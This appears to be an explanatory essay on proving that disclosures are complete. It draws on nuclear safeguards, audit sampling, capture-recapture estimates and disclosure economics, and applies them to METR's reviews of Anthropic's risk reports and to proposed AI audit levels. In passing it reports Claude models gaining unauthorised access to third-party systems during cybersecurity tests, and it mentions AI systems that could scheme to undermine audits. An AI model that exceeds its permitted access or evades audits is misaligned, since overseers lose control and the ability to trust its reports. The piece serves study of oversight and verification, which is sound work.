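# Proving that disclosed information is complete: the completeness problem in verification

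## What it means for a disclosure to be complete

Many agreements depend on one party telling another what it has. A state that joins an arms control treaty lists its facilities and materials, a company opens its books to an auditor, and an AI developer publishes an account of its models' risks. Whoever checks such a disclosure can start from its entries and verify that they are true, though this can be slow and expensive. Verifying that nothing important has been left out is a different task, because nobody can inspect a site, a debt or a computer program without first suspecting that it exists. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades, and in January 2026 a large group of AI researchers took it up as the "completeness problem".

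Later that year, on August 14, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of its own products. The report has sections on unreleased models, redactions and the limitations of the company's internal monitoring. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the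 public version could in principle have confirmed that every sentence was true and still have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

In this case, Anthropic is the declaring party, the state or company that discloses information about itself, and METR is the verifier, which checks the disclosure. The declaration is what the declaring party hands over. It can be a list of facts, sites, materials, systems or activities, and here it is a risk report. Its scope is the agreed set of things it must cover. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true. A material omission is something within the scope that is left out, by mistake or on purpose, and would change the verifier's conclusion. A declaration is complete if it has no material omissions.

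This definition ties completeness to a particular conclusion, so a disclosure can leave information out and still be complete. The same omission can matter for one conclusion and hardly at all for another. The withheld examples lowered METR's view of the monitoring, but METR still agreed that the risk was low. The omission was material for a reader who wanted to know how well Anthropic monitors its models, but it is less clear whether it was material for one who wanted only the overall risk rating.

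METR could spot the gap because it had a fuller version of the report than the public did. But Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their review as relatively lightweight, worked solely from that internal version, so they had nothing to compare it with if it had omissions of its own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found the public report reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That is a large presumption, and a verifier of completeness has to establish that it is true.

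The word "silently" matters too, because a silent omission doesn't warn readers that anything is missing. In November METR published a second and much deeper study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so its readers know that something is missing and have a rough idea of what.

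Sometimes a disclosure omits only a qualification. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Although 1.97 is less than two, "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

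All of this assumes that the parties know what a declaration should cover, which is doubtful for AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She writes that no company makes public safety claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that the claims companies do make are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She would rather see outside investigators produce much more evidence first. Her objection is reasonable, because "complete" has no fixed meaning without an agreed scope. But it has less force where the parties can count what must be disclosed. For example, two sides could write down "all training runs above a certain size" as a scope today, whatever they think about the science of misalignment.

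### Missing facts, missing things, missing actors

Omissions differ in what a verifier would need to notice them. The mildest kind leaves out a fact about something already in the declaration. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with automated filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left these filters off for its contractors' conversations until April 2026 and disclosed this in the August report. During those eleven months, an outsider could know that the filters existed but not that they were off for contractors. This omission is mild because a verifier who knows about a filter can at least ask for its logs.

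Omitting an entire building, stock of material, model or training run from a declaration is worse, because outsiders then have nothing to ask about. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a nuclear weapons programme outside its declared sites. Anthropic's August report disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that the company has no plans to ship. If Anthropic had left it out, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it, since they never get to use it.

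A declaration can also have a missing actor, which is a person, team or outside organisation whose activity it does not mention. For example, an employee could copy a model and run it elsewhere while every declared machine remains in place with its logs in order. Checking those machines again would do little to reveal this. The verifier needs a trace of the copying or somebody who knows about it.

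Any of these gaps can arise by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. To find the incidents, the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which it believed were all those in which Claude could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and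 no others of similar or worse severity.

The company had decided to publish and had no evident reason to report only three. It still got the number wrong, because it chose where to look based on its own understanding of its systems. Preparing records for an outsider exposed the mistake.

Smaller errors of this kind also occur in routine reporting. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate for its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

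An omission, such as an unreported fourth incident, makes a disclosure incomplete whether somebody hid it or overlooked it. But the motive matters a great deal when the verifier chooses a method. A party that has made an honest mistake will help look for it, and a wider search has a fair chance of finding it. A party that is concealing something knows roughly how the verifier will search and can keep the omission outside that search. Methods that work well against carelessness may therefore do very little against fraud, and a verifier who reports finding no omissions should say which of the two the search could have caught.

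### Where the term comes from

The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency asks whether what a state declared is true and whether the state declared everything it had to. Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Managers who sign a set of accounts implicitly assert, among other things, that the recorded items exist and that every item that belongs in the accounts is there. Auditors call the second of these the completeness assertion. They commonly worry about unpaid debts, because omitting a debt makes the finances look healthier than they are.

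"Completeness" has a different meaning in the theory of proof systems, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. A proof system is complete if an honest prover can get any true statement accepted with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. It is sound if no prover can get a false statement accepted with probability greater than some small δ. An arms inspector wants a guarantee that a cheat cannot pass off the statement "this declaration omits nothing material" when it is false. That guarantee is called soundness in the language of proof systems. From here on, "completeness" has the inspector's and the auditor's meaning.

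The fullest statement of the problem for AI companies is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists three obstacles to audits that would deserve high confidence. The first is completeness. Auditors at high levels of assurance cannot just analyse what a company gives them; they also need confidence that it has not left out anything that would change the audit's conclusions. Another obstacle is the trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that would reassure an auditor is often the same information the company has good reason to protect, or is hard to separate from it. The last is the need for continuous monitoring, because findings can quickly go out of date.

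Brundage and colleagues argue that this is hard because small acts can have large consequences in AI. Their examples are somebody disabling a safety feature and somebody carrying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a data centre on a USB stick. A disclosure that misses the first act omits a fact about a declared system, while one that misses the second omits an actor and, afterwards, a copy of the model. Neither act needs a building or a conspicuous amount of electricity. They conclude that it is inherently difficult, if not impossible, to have high confidence in a company's risk posture by analysing a single AI system in isolation.

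They apply the argument to mistakes as well as deception, but expect deception to be harder to rule out. They also expect that auditors will eventually have to plan for AI systems that scheme to undermine an audit, which would add a non-human to the list of missing actors. In January 2026, they thought this was at least a few months away.

They want information that is only "complete-enough" to rule out most possible errors and fraud. They would combine rewards for whistleblowers with compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power, to limit both the computing power that nobody can account for and the models whose origin nobody knows. Where a company refuses access without adequate justification, they would have auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. They also see promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company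 prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. Such a proof covers only data that the parties have specified beforehand, so it can be flawless in the computer scientist's sense and still establish nothing about records outside that set.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access from the previous level and adds more.

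| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Feasible when, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; organisation chart, list of key staff, written statements by the company | Dangerous capabilities that surface in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems or training runs; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Already |
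| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing power; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate compute accounting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027, if significant investment began soon |
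| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Relatively small hidden training runs; shadow systems; selective disclosure | Evasion techniques that the designers have never thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

Audits begin to test whether a disclosure is complete only at AAL-3, where auditors can find undisclosed training runs, though only major ones. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence but assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the floor for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could therefore meet the near-term goal while its auditors still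 took its word that it had no hidden training runs.

Cost and feasibility are practical reasons for stopping there. The paper loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. The dates in the last column are the paper's guesses, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are marked as uncertain.

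The date for AAL-2 has since passed, and METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how far practice has come. The October review of the misalignment section hardly belongs on the scale, because the reviewers read a document and tested no models for it. The November assessment comes closer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff into the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and METR took no payment. The assessment resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and kinds of access, but it seems to fall short of one because its subject was much narrower. METR studied only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whereas an AAL-2 audit covers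 the company's safety practices more broadly, and its auditors reproduce a sample of internal evaluations and confirm that the models they examined are the ones in use.

While that assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was going further and giving a six-person METR team nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment staff, along with company hardware and a workspace (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic kept no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. This arrangement is close to the embedded auditors whom Brundage and colleagues suggest as a low-tech route to continuous monitoring, but it still falls some way short of the AAL-3 authority to examine any system, process or decision. Evaluators with the same access as the company's risk staff will also tend to miss the same things. In July 2026,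 for example, Anthropic's staff did not know which of their transcripts had been connected to the internet.

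## Why omissions are harder to rule out than false statements

Anthropic's staff would still have missed the fourth incident if they had reread their 141,000 transcripts more carefully, because it was in a transcript outside that set. Careful checking helps a verifier learn more about the material it already has, which does not include whatever was omitted.

One example is enough to prove that something exists. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. No such demonstration can prove that a state lacks a capability. Similarly, a state that claims to have no other sites is making a claim about every place it controls.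 However many compliant buildings it shows inspectors, it could still have an undisclosed site elsewhere.

Omissions are also hard to rule out when the disclosure concerns people and laws. A state can give a credible account of what a particular team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can also publish its laws against that work and its record of enforcing them, but a secret order to ignore those laws would not change the published record.

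Let D be the set of things in the declaration and S the set of things that exist within the scope. The declaration is correct if everything in D is also in S, and complete if everything in S is also in D. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definitions for large databases of facts. It adds a measure called recall, which for a correct declaration is the size of D divided by the size of S. The verifier has D but not S, so it can check correctness by examining each entry in D. To check completeness the same way, it would have to examine each entry in S, but if it had S it would not need the declaration.

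This also means that the verifier cannot tell how much of its search for omissions remains. After checking 60 of 100 declared entries, it knows that 40 are left, but after a year of looking for undeclared sites without finding any, it may have had nothing to find or may have barely begun. The declaring party also decides how long the list is. If it leaves out half of its sites, whether by oversight or because it benefits from hiding them, the correctness check becomes quicker, cheaper and more likely to find no errors.

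Razniewski and colleagues decline to give a real example of an incomplete database entry because, whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers filled the gap and the example no longer held. Honest omissions are often easy to repair once somebody has pointed them out, but finding them is harder.

### Sampling the declaration

Verifiers rarely have time to check every entry, so they take a sample. Suppose a company lists 1,000 shipments and 50 entries are false. An auditor who picks 100 entries at random has more than a 99% chance of picking at least one false entry. Now suppose all 1,000 entries are true, but the company left another 50 shipments off the list. The auditor's sample cannot include any of the missing shipments, even if the auditor checks all 1,000 entries.

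The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States. Its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, warns that auditors cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. A sample should represent the whole population, so every item needs an opportunity to be selected, and an omitted item has none. Extrapolating from the sample doesn't help either. In the standard's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects a total of $60,000. That projection covers only those 1,000 items.

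The PCAOB separates the risk of an unlucky draw, which shrinks as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which includes the risk of choosing a procedure that could never have found the problem. For example, an auditor can ask customers to confirm the debts that a company has recorded, but their answers do not reliably reveal debts that it has not recorded. An auditor who examines every record eliminates the risk of an unlucky draw and can learn a lot about false entries, but may still learn almost nothing about missing ones.

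### Starting from somebody else's records

Auditors work around this by reversing the direction of the test. To check whether recorded sales happened, they start with the books and look for supporting documents. To check whether the books leave anything out, they start with a source that would include the omitted items and look for those items in the books. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, treats this as a question of relevance, because a procedure designed to catch overstatement may provide no evidence about understatement. The PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded purchases in a sample of the company's later cash payments, and for unrecorded sales in a sample of shipping documents.

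Suppose a company closes its books on December 31 and leaves out $80,000 that it owes for machine parts delivered on December 20. Every debt it does list is genuine. In February the auditor checks the bank's record of January payments, finds $80,000 paid to a parts supplier and asks what it was for. The delivery note has a December date, so the company owed the money at the end of the year, but the auditor can't find the debt in the December books.

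This works because the company could not easily stop the supplier from seeking payment or the bank from recording the transfer. The bank statement is an independent record, meaning evidence outside the declaring party's control in which an omitted item would still leave a trace. If the company had printed the list of January payments itself, it could have deleted the line for $80,000. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test whether that information is complete, or to test the company's controls over it. An auditor who relies on the company's list of payments has to establish that the list is complete, and may have to do the same for whatever record the list is checked against. These checks settle the matter only when they reach a record that someone other than the company keeps. The auditor cannot just ask the managers whether they have forgotten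 anything, because the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence.

Even a bank's record will not show a bill that the company has yet to pay when the auditor looks, or one that it paid from an account the auditor does not know about. But to hide a bill from the search, a dishonest company must not only leave it out of its books but also delay the payment, hide an account or bring the supplier into the scheme, and each of these may leave traces.

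### Estimating what two lists both missed

A verifier with two independent records can catch particular omissions and also estimate how many items appear in neither record. Suppose the verifier has found 200 sites in satellite images and 150 in customs records, and 120 sites are on both lists. The satellite list contains 120 of the 150 customs sites, or 80%. If the customs sites are a fair cross-section of all sites, the satellite list contains about 80% of all sites too, so its 200 entries imply a total of about 250. The verifier has seen 200 + 150 − 120 = 230 of them, so about 20 are missing from both lists.

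In general, if each of n sites has a chance p₁ of being on one list and an independent chance p₂ of being on the other, the expected overlap is n × p₁ × p₂. If the lists have N₁ and N₂ entries and share N₁₂ of them, estimating p₁ as N₁/n and p₂ as N₂/n gives n = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂, which here is 200 × 150 / 120 = 250. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and biologists use it to count animals. In an illustration by Razniewski and colleagues, a biologist marks seven of the 18 fish in a pond, finds the next day that 40% of a new catch have marks, and estimates that the pond contains about 17 fish.

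*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out the four assumptions on which the formula depends: the population does not change between the two counts, all its members have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list, appearing on one list does not affect a member's chance of appearing on the other, and the lists are matched without error. Small violations can change the estimate substantially. If analysts fail to recognise 20 of the 120 shared sites, perhaps because the two lists spell the names differently, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimate rises to 300. They would also count 250 distinct sites, so they would conclude that 50 were missing instead of 20.

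Deliberate hiding makes the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error. If there were a further 100 sites, all underground and supplied by smugglers, they would appear in neither the satellite images nor the customs records. The three counts would stay at 200, 150 and 120, and the estimate would stay at 250, but the true number would be 350. The formula estimates only the number of sites that could have appeared in these sources.

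A cheat can hide omissions even better if the verifier uses the declaration as one of the two lists. Suppose the declaration has 200 sites and the verifier privately knows of 150. If the declaring party guesses which sites the verifier knows about and declares all of them, the overlap is 150 and the estimate is 200 × 150 / 150 = 200. That equals the number of sites declared, so the declaration looks complete however many sites it leaves out. The same thing happens without any dishonesty if the verifier builds its own list by following up entries in the declaration. Razniewski and colleagues make this point about databases, where the second sample has to come from the real world and not from records already in the database.

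Adding lists helps, but the estimate always depends on an assumption. With three lists, there are eight possible patterns of presence and absence. The verifier can count the items in seven of them, but not the items missing from all three lists, which are the ones it wants to know about. To estimate how many there are, analysts have to assume some relation between recorded and unrecorded items. Dulce Rubio and colleagues use an assumption that is weaker than full independence when there are at least three lists. They applied it to three lists of deaths in the Gaza Strip between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024, and estimated 59,441 deaths (95% interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% more than the official statistics. The interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the assumption about unrecorded deaths is wrong.

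Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) examine how much estimates depend on that assumption in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They show that two models that differ only in what they assume about the unobserved part can fit the observed data equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. More data from the same lists cannot settle which model is right. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise analysts to publish no estimate if they cannot justify an assumption from what they know about the case.

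A verifier who suspects concealment can seldom justify relying on a comparison of lists to estimate how many items are missing, because the declaring party has every reason to keep its worst items off all of them. The method is still useful for finding carelessness, and a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking once someone has checked that items were matched correctly across the lists. A low estimate gives much less assurance that the disclosure is complete.

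### What a clean search leaves behind

Verifiers can also search the territory directly, more than once. Suppose that, before any search, there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden site. Each search has a 50% chance of finding the site if it exists, the searches are independent, and none of them raises a false alarm. If three searches find nothing, the chance that the state has a hidden site falls to about 3%.

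Of 1,000 states in this position, 800 would have no hidden site and 200 would have one. Three searches would miss the site in one case out of eight, or 25 of the 200. The searches would therefore find nothing in 825 states, and about 3% of those would have a hidden site. A fourth search would halve the 25 again, and with enough searches almost no doubt would remain.

Now suppose that 30% of hidden sites are undetectable by any of these searches, perhaps because every search relies on satellite images and those sites are underground. Of the 200 states with a hidden site, 60 have an undetectable one and will always come out clean. The searches miss one in eight of the other 140, or 17.5 on average. So 77.5 of the 877.5 clean results, about 9%, come from states with a hidden site. More searches of the same kind could find the remaining 17.5 detectable sites, but that share would still be 60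 out of 860, or about 7%.

| Searches that found nothing | Chance of a hidden site if the searches can detect all kinds | Chance of a hidden site if 30% are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 2 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 0% | Stays at about 7% |

After several clean results, a verifier can learn more from a new method than from repeating the old one. After three clean searches, underground sites, which those searches cannot detect, make up more than three quarters of the remaining doubt. A fourth search of the same kind would reduce the doubt only from about 9% to 8%. A new method, such as interviewing construction workers, that finds half of the underground sites and none of the others would reduce it to under 6% in a single use, even though it cannot detect most hidden sites. For the same reason, three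 auditors who read the same company's logs are roughly as good as one at detecting anything missing from the logs.

The 30% in this example is invented, and a real verifier would have trouble measuring the real figure, because clean results look the same whether the blind spot is large or small. A verifier can hide test items and see whether its searchers find them, but this measures performance only against the tricks the testers thought of.

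Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar ceiling when they studied witnesses in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect, and after a certain point additional agreeing witnesses lower it. Witnesses in a fair line-up should sometimes disagree, so a long unanimous run suggests bias.

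When there is nothing to find, we would expect every search to come back clean, so repeated clean results aren't suspicious. But the line-up result still applies where honest parties normally make some mistakes. If most declarations of a certain size contain a few errors, one with none may deserve further checking.

Veterinary authorities make a related calculation when they declare a country free of a cattle disease. Absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, which Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, regard as impossible. Authorities instead choose a "design prevalence", the share of infected animals they want to be able to detect, and calculate how likely their testing would be to miss an infection at that level. With a perfect test and a large population, a random sample of n animals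 misses a disease of prevalence π with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of detecting the disease, they must test 149 animals if 2% are infected and almost 3,000 if 0.1% are.

Whether a search can establish absence can depend on the threshold, the smallest prevalence it must rule out. According to *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations*, 22 years of surveillance on one island supported the conclusion that the koalas there were free of the infection, with at least 95% confidence, if an outbreak would affect at least 2% of them and the yearly chance of a new introduction was at most 7%. For a threshold of 1% or less, the data could not guarantee that level of confidence. Arms inspectors and AI auditors usually face a harder problem, because a single undeclared site or training run may change their conclusion. A report that they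 found nothing means little unless it also states how small an omission they would have detected.

### Proving a negative

Proving that a disclosure is complete means proving a negative, and Hales (2005) argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* that people can do this as well as they can prove anything else. If unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them. It contains none, so unicorns never existed. This argument is valid, and inspectors use the same one: if there were an undeclared site, their search would have found it, and the search found nothing. They have to defend the premise that the search would have found such a site. The arithmetic above shows that this premise can be badly wrong without any sign of the error.

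Hales also observes that experience never makes any claim certain, whether positive or negative. The example is "all swans are white", which seemed safe until black swans were found in Australia. This is true, but the asymmetry remains, because one bird was enough to show that black swans exist. "All swans are white" means that there are no swans of any other colour, so it is a claim about everything in scope, as a claim of completeness is.

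Whether a claim is worded negatively or positively is a poor guide to whether a verifier can prove it. A verifier can check the negative claim "There is no reactor in this shed" in a few minutes. The positive claim "Every model that the company trained went through safety tests" is very hard to check, because the verifier would need to know about every model.

Inspectors can easily verify that a shed contains no reactor because its walls limit the search, they know what a reactor looks like, they can see into every corner, and nobody can remove a reactor during the inspection. If any of these conditions is missing, the proof fails. Harack and colleagues compare this kind of verification to proof by exhaustion in formal logic, which establishes a claim by checking every possible case. Exhaustion requires a finite set of cases, a way to tell which cases belong to it, and a test that works on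 each.

It can be hard to define what belongs on a complete list. Razniewski and colleagues contrast the mountains above 1,000 metres in a given country, which form a well-defined set, with Albert Einstein's hobbies. Einstein played the violin, but nobody can make a complete list of his hobbies without first deciding whether going for walks counts as one. Similarly, for an AI company, "every AI chip in this building" can be a well-defined set, but "everything the company knows that bears on the risk of misalignment" cannot.

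Inspectors can sometimes establish completeness without searching everywhere, if nothing can enter the scope without leaving a record. For example, students have to enrol, so a name missing from the university's register normally means that the person is not a student. Computer scientists call this inference the closed-world assumption, under which whatever is absent from the database is taken to be false. Under the open-world assumption, absence means only that the answer is unknown. The register supports the stronger inference because students have to enrol, and it would stop doing so if the university let people study without enrolling.

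A trustworthy total is another way to close a scope. If a reliable source puts the number of people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics at 218, and a database lists 218 different people, then the database is complete, provided that every entry is correct. If an entry is false, a real winner is missing even though the count matches. A verifier who relies on the total must therefore also check that each entry is correct, a check that could not establish completeness without the total.

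Often the verifier can check for omissions in only part of the scope. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* describes a search for a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. The researchers had not sampled every municipality and province, so they limited their findings on freedom from disease to the ones they had. An inspector whom a state keeps out of certain buildings should likewise exclude those buildings from the conclusion.

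A verifier may need only part of the disclosed information to be complete. Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Databases under the Partial Closed-world Assumption*, studied the school records of the province of Bolzano in Italy. Each school maintains its own data, and the combined database is notoriously incomplete, yet officials use it to decide where to open classes and send teachers. They worked out which parts must be complete for a particular question to have a reliable answer. In their toy example, the database lacks one girl's enrolment and one male teacher's personal details, but it still correctly identifies which students are male. A verifier can likewise start from the conclusion it wants to reach, work out which omissions would change it, and try to rule those out.

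For large and spread-out activities, it may be easier to account for the whole supply of an input they all need. Harack and colleagues note that verification usually starts from declared sites and activities, with separate efforts to catch omissions, but that it can also use a key input whose total quantity is finite and known. The more of that input the declared activities account for, the less is left for undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors apply this principle to uranium and plutonium, and verifiers could apply it to computing power for AI. The method depends on knowing the correct total. If a state makes chips in secret, it has more than the verifier thinks, and the accounts for the known chips can balance without revealing the extra ones. But the money and skilled people the state puts into its known factories are not available for secret ones, so the verifier may still be able to estimate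 roughly how many chips it could be missing.

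## When rewards and penalties bring out the whole truth

A verifier would have far less searching to do if the declaring party had good reasons to report everything. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when this happens, mostly between sellers and buyers. They found that under certain conditions nearly everyone discloses everything, even without a law or inspector, because silence makes a worse impression than almost anything they could admit.

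### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose many AI companies have tested their models, and each knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A company can publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot fake one. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. When a company says nothing, customers assume its score is the average for silent companies.

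If nobody publishes at first, customers credit every company with 0.5. Companies that scored above 0.5 lose money this way, so they all publish. Customers can work out that the companies still silent have scores between 0 and 0.5, so they lower their estimate to 0.25. A company with 0.4, which gained from staying silent when the estimate was 0.5, now does better by publishing. Once everyone above 0.25 has published, the estimate drops to 0.125, and so on. The process ends when customers assume that any silent company scored 0, and only a company that did score 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

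Vague statements unravel in the same way. If a company truthfully says its score is "above 0.3", customers should assume it is barely above 0.3, because a company with 0.6 would have said so. If it publishes nine of its ten test results, readers should assume the tenth was terrible. Auditors apply the same logic when they draw adverse inferences from a company's refusal to give them access.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

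- Everyone knows that the company holds evidence, and what kind.
- The company can show the evidence without cost.
- It cannot forge the evidence.
- Everyone knows which way the company wants them to judge it. (Here, it always wants to look safer.)
- The audience draws the harsh conclusion from silence.

The last assumption often fails. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) found that people in laboratory experiments were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information, so those who withheld it benefited. Alan Mathios (2000) found something similar with salad dressings in American supermarkets. Before the law made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat dressings carried them and most fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once labels were compulsory, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the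 worst about unlabelled bottles.

Disclosure costs also stop the unravelling early, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose that publishing costs a company 0.1 on the same scale, perhaps because the evidence helps its rivals. If everyone below some score t stays silent, customers credit them with t/2. A company scoring exactly t gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, which are equal when t is 0.2. So companies below 0.2 stay silent, and customers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst. AI developers bear such costs, and Anthropic cited them when it redacted much of METR's November evidence.

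### When there may be nothing to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the company holds evidence. A company with a bad score can then pass for one that has no score.

Suppose that 300 of 1,200 companies never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. The other 900 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the 300 of them with scores below one third stay silent. Those 300 have an average score of one sixth. Customers now face 600 silent companies. The untested half have an expected score of one half, so the average over all 600 is one third. A tested company with a score above one third gains by publishing, and one with a score below it would lose, so no company has a reason to change its choice. The unravelling stops with a quarter of all the companies hiding bad results.

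In general, let p be the chance that a company holds no evidence and t the score below which informed companies stay silent. A company at t must get the same from publishing as from silence:

t = [p × ½ + (1 − p) × t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p) × t]

The top of the fraction adds up the scores of the untested companies and of those hiding a score below t, and the bottom is the share of companies that say nothing. Multiplying out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, whose positive solution is t = √p/(1 + √p). When p is one quarter, √p is one half and t is one third, as in the example. Putting t back into the bottom of the fraction gives √p, the share of all companies that stay silent.

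| Chance of holding no evidence (p) | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

Even slight doubt about whether a company has been tested lets many companies hide bad scores. If 1% of companies are untested, 10% stay silent, and 90% of the silent companies are hiding a bad score. Customers judge silent companies correctly on average, but they cannot tell which ones are untested.

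Verification is like Dye's case because the verifier does not know what exists. When a declaration does not mention a second enrichment plant, the verifier cannot tell whether there was one to mention. In one respect this is worse than Dye's example, because an untested company is only average, whereas a state with no hidden plant is the best kind of state and is still silent about hidden plants. It would like to set itself apart from the cheats, but it has no evidence of absence to publish, so the unravelling never starts. If a verifier thinks that one state in five has a hidden site, and no state ever reports one, a particular state's silence leaves that estimate at one in five.

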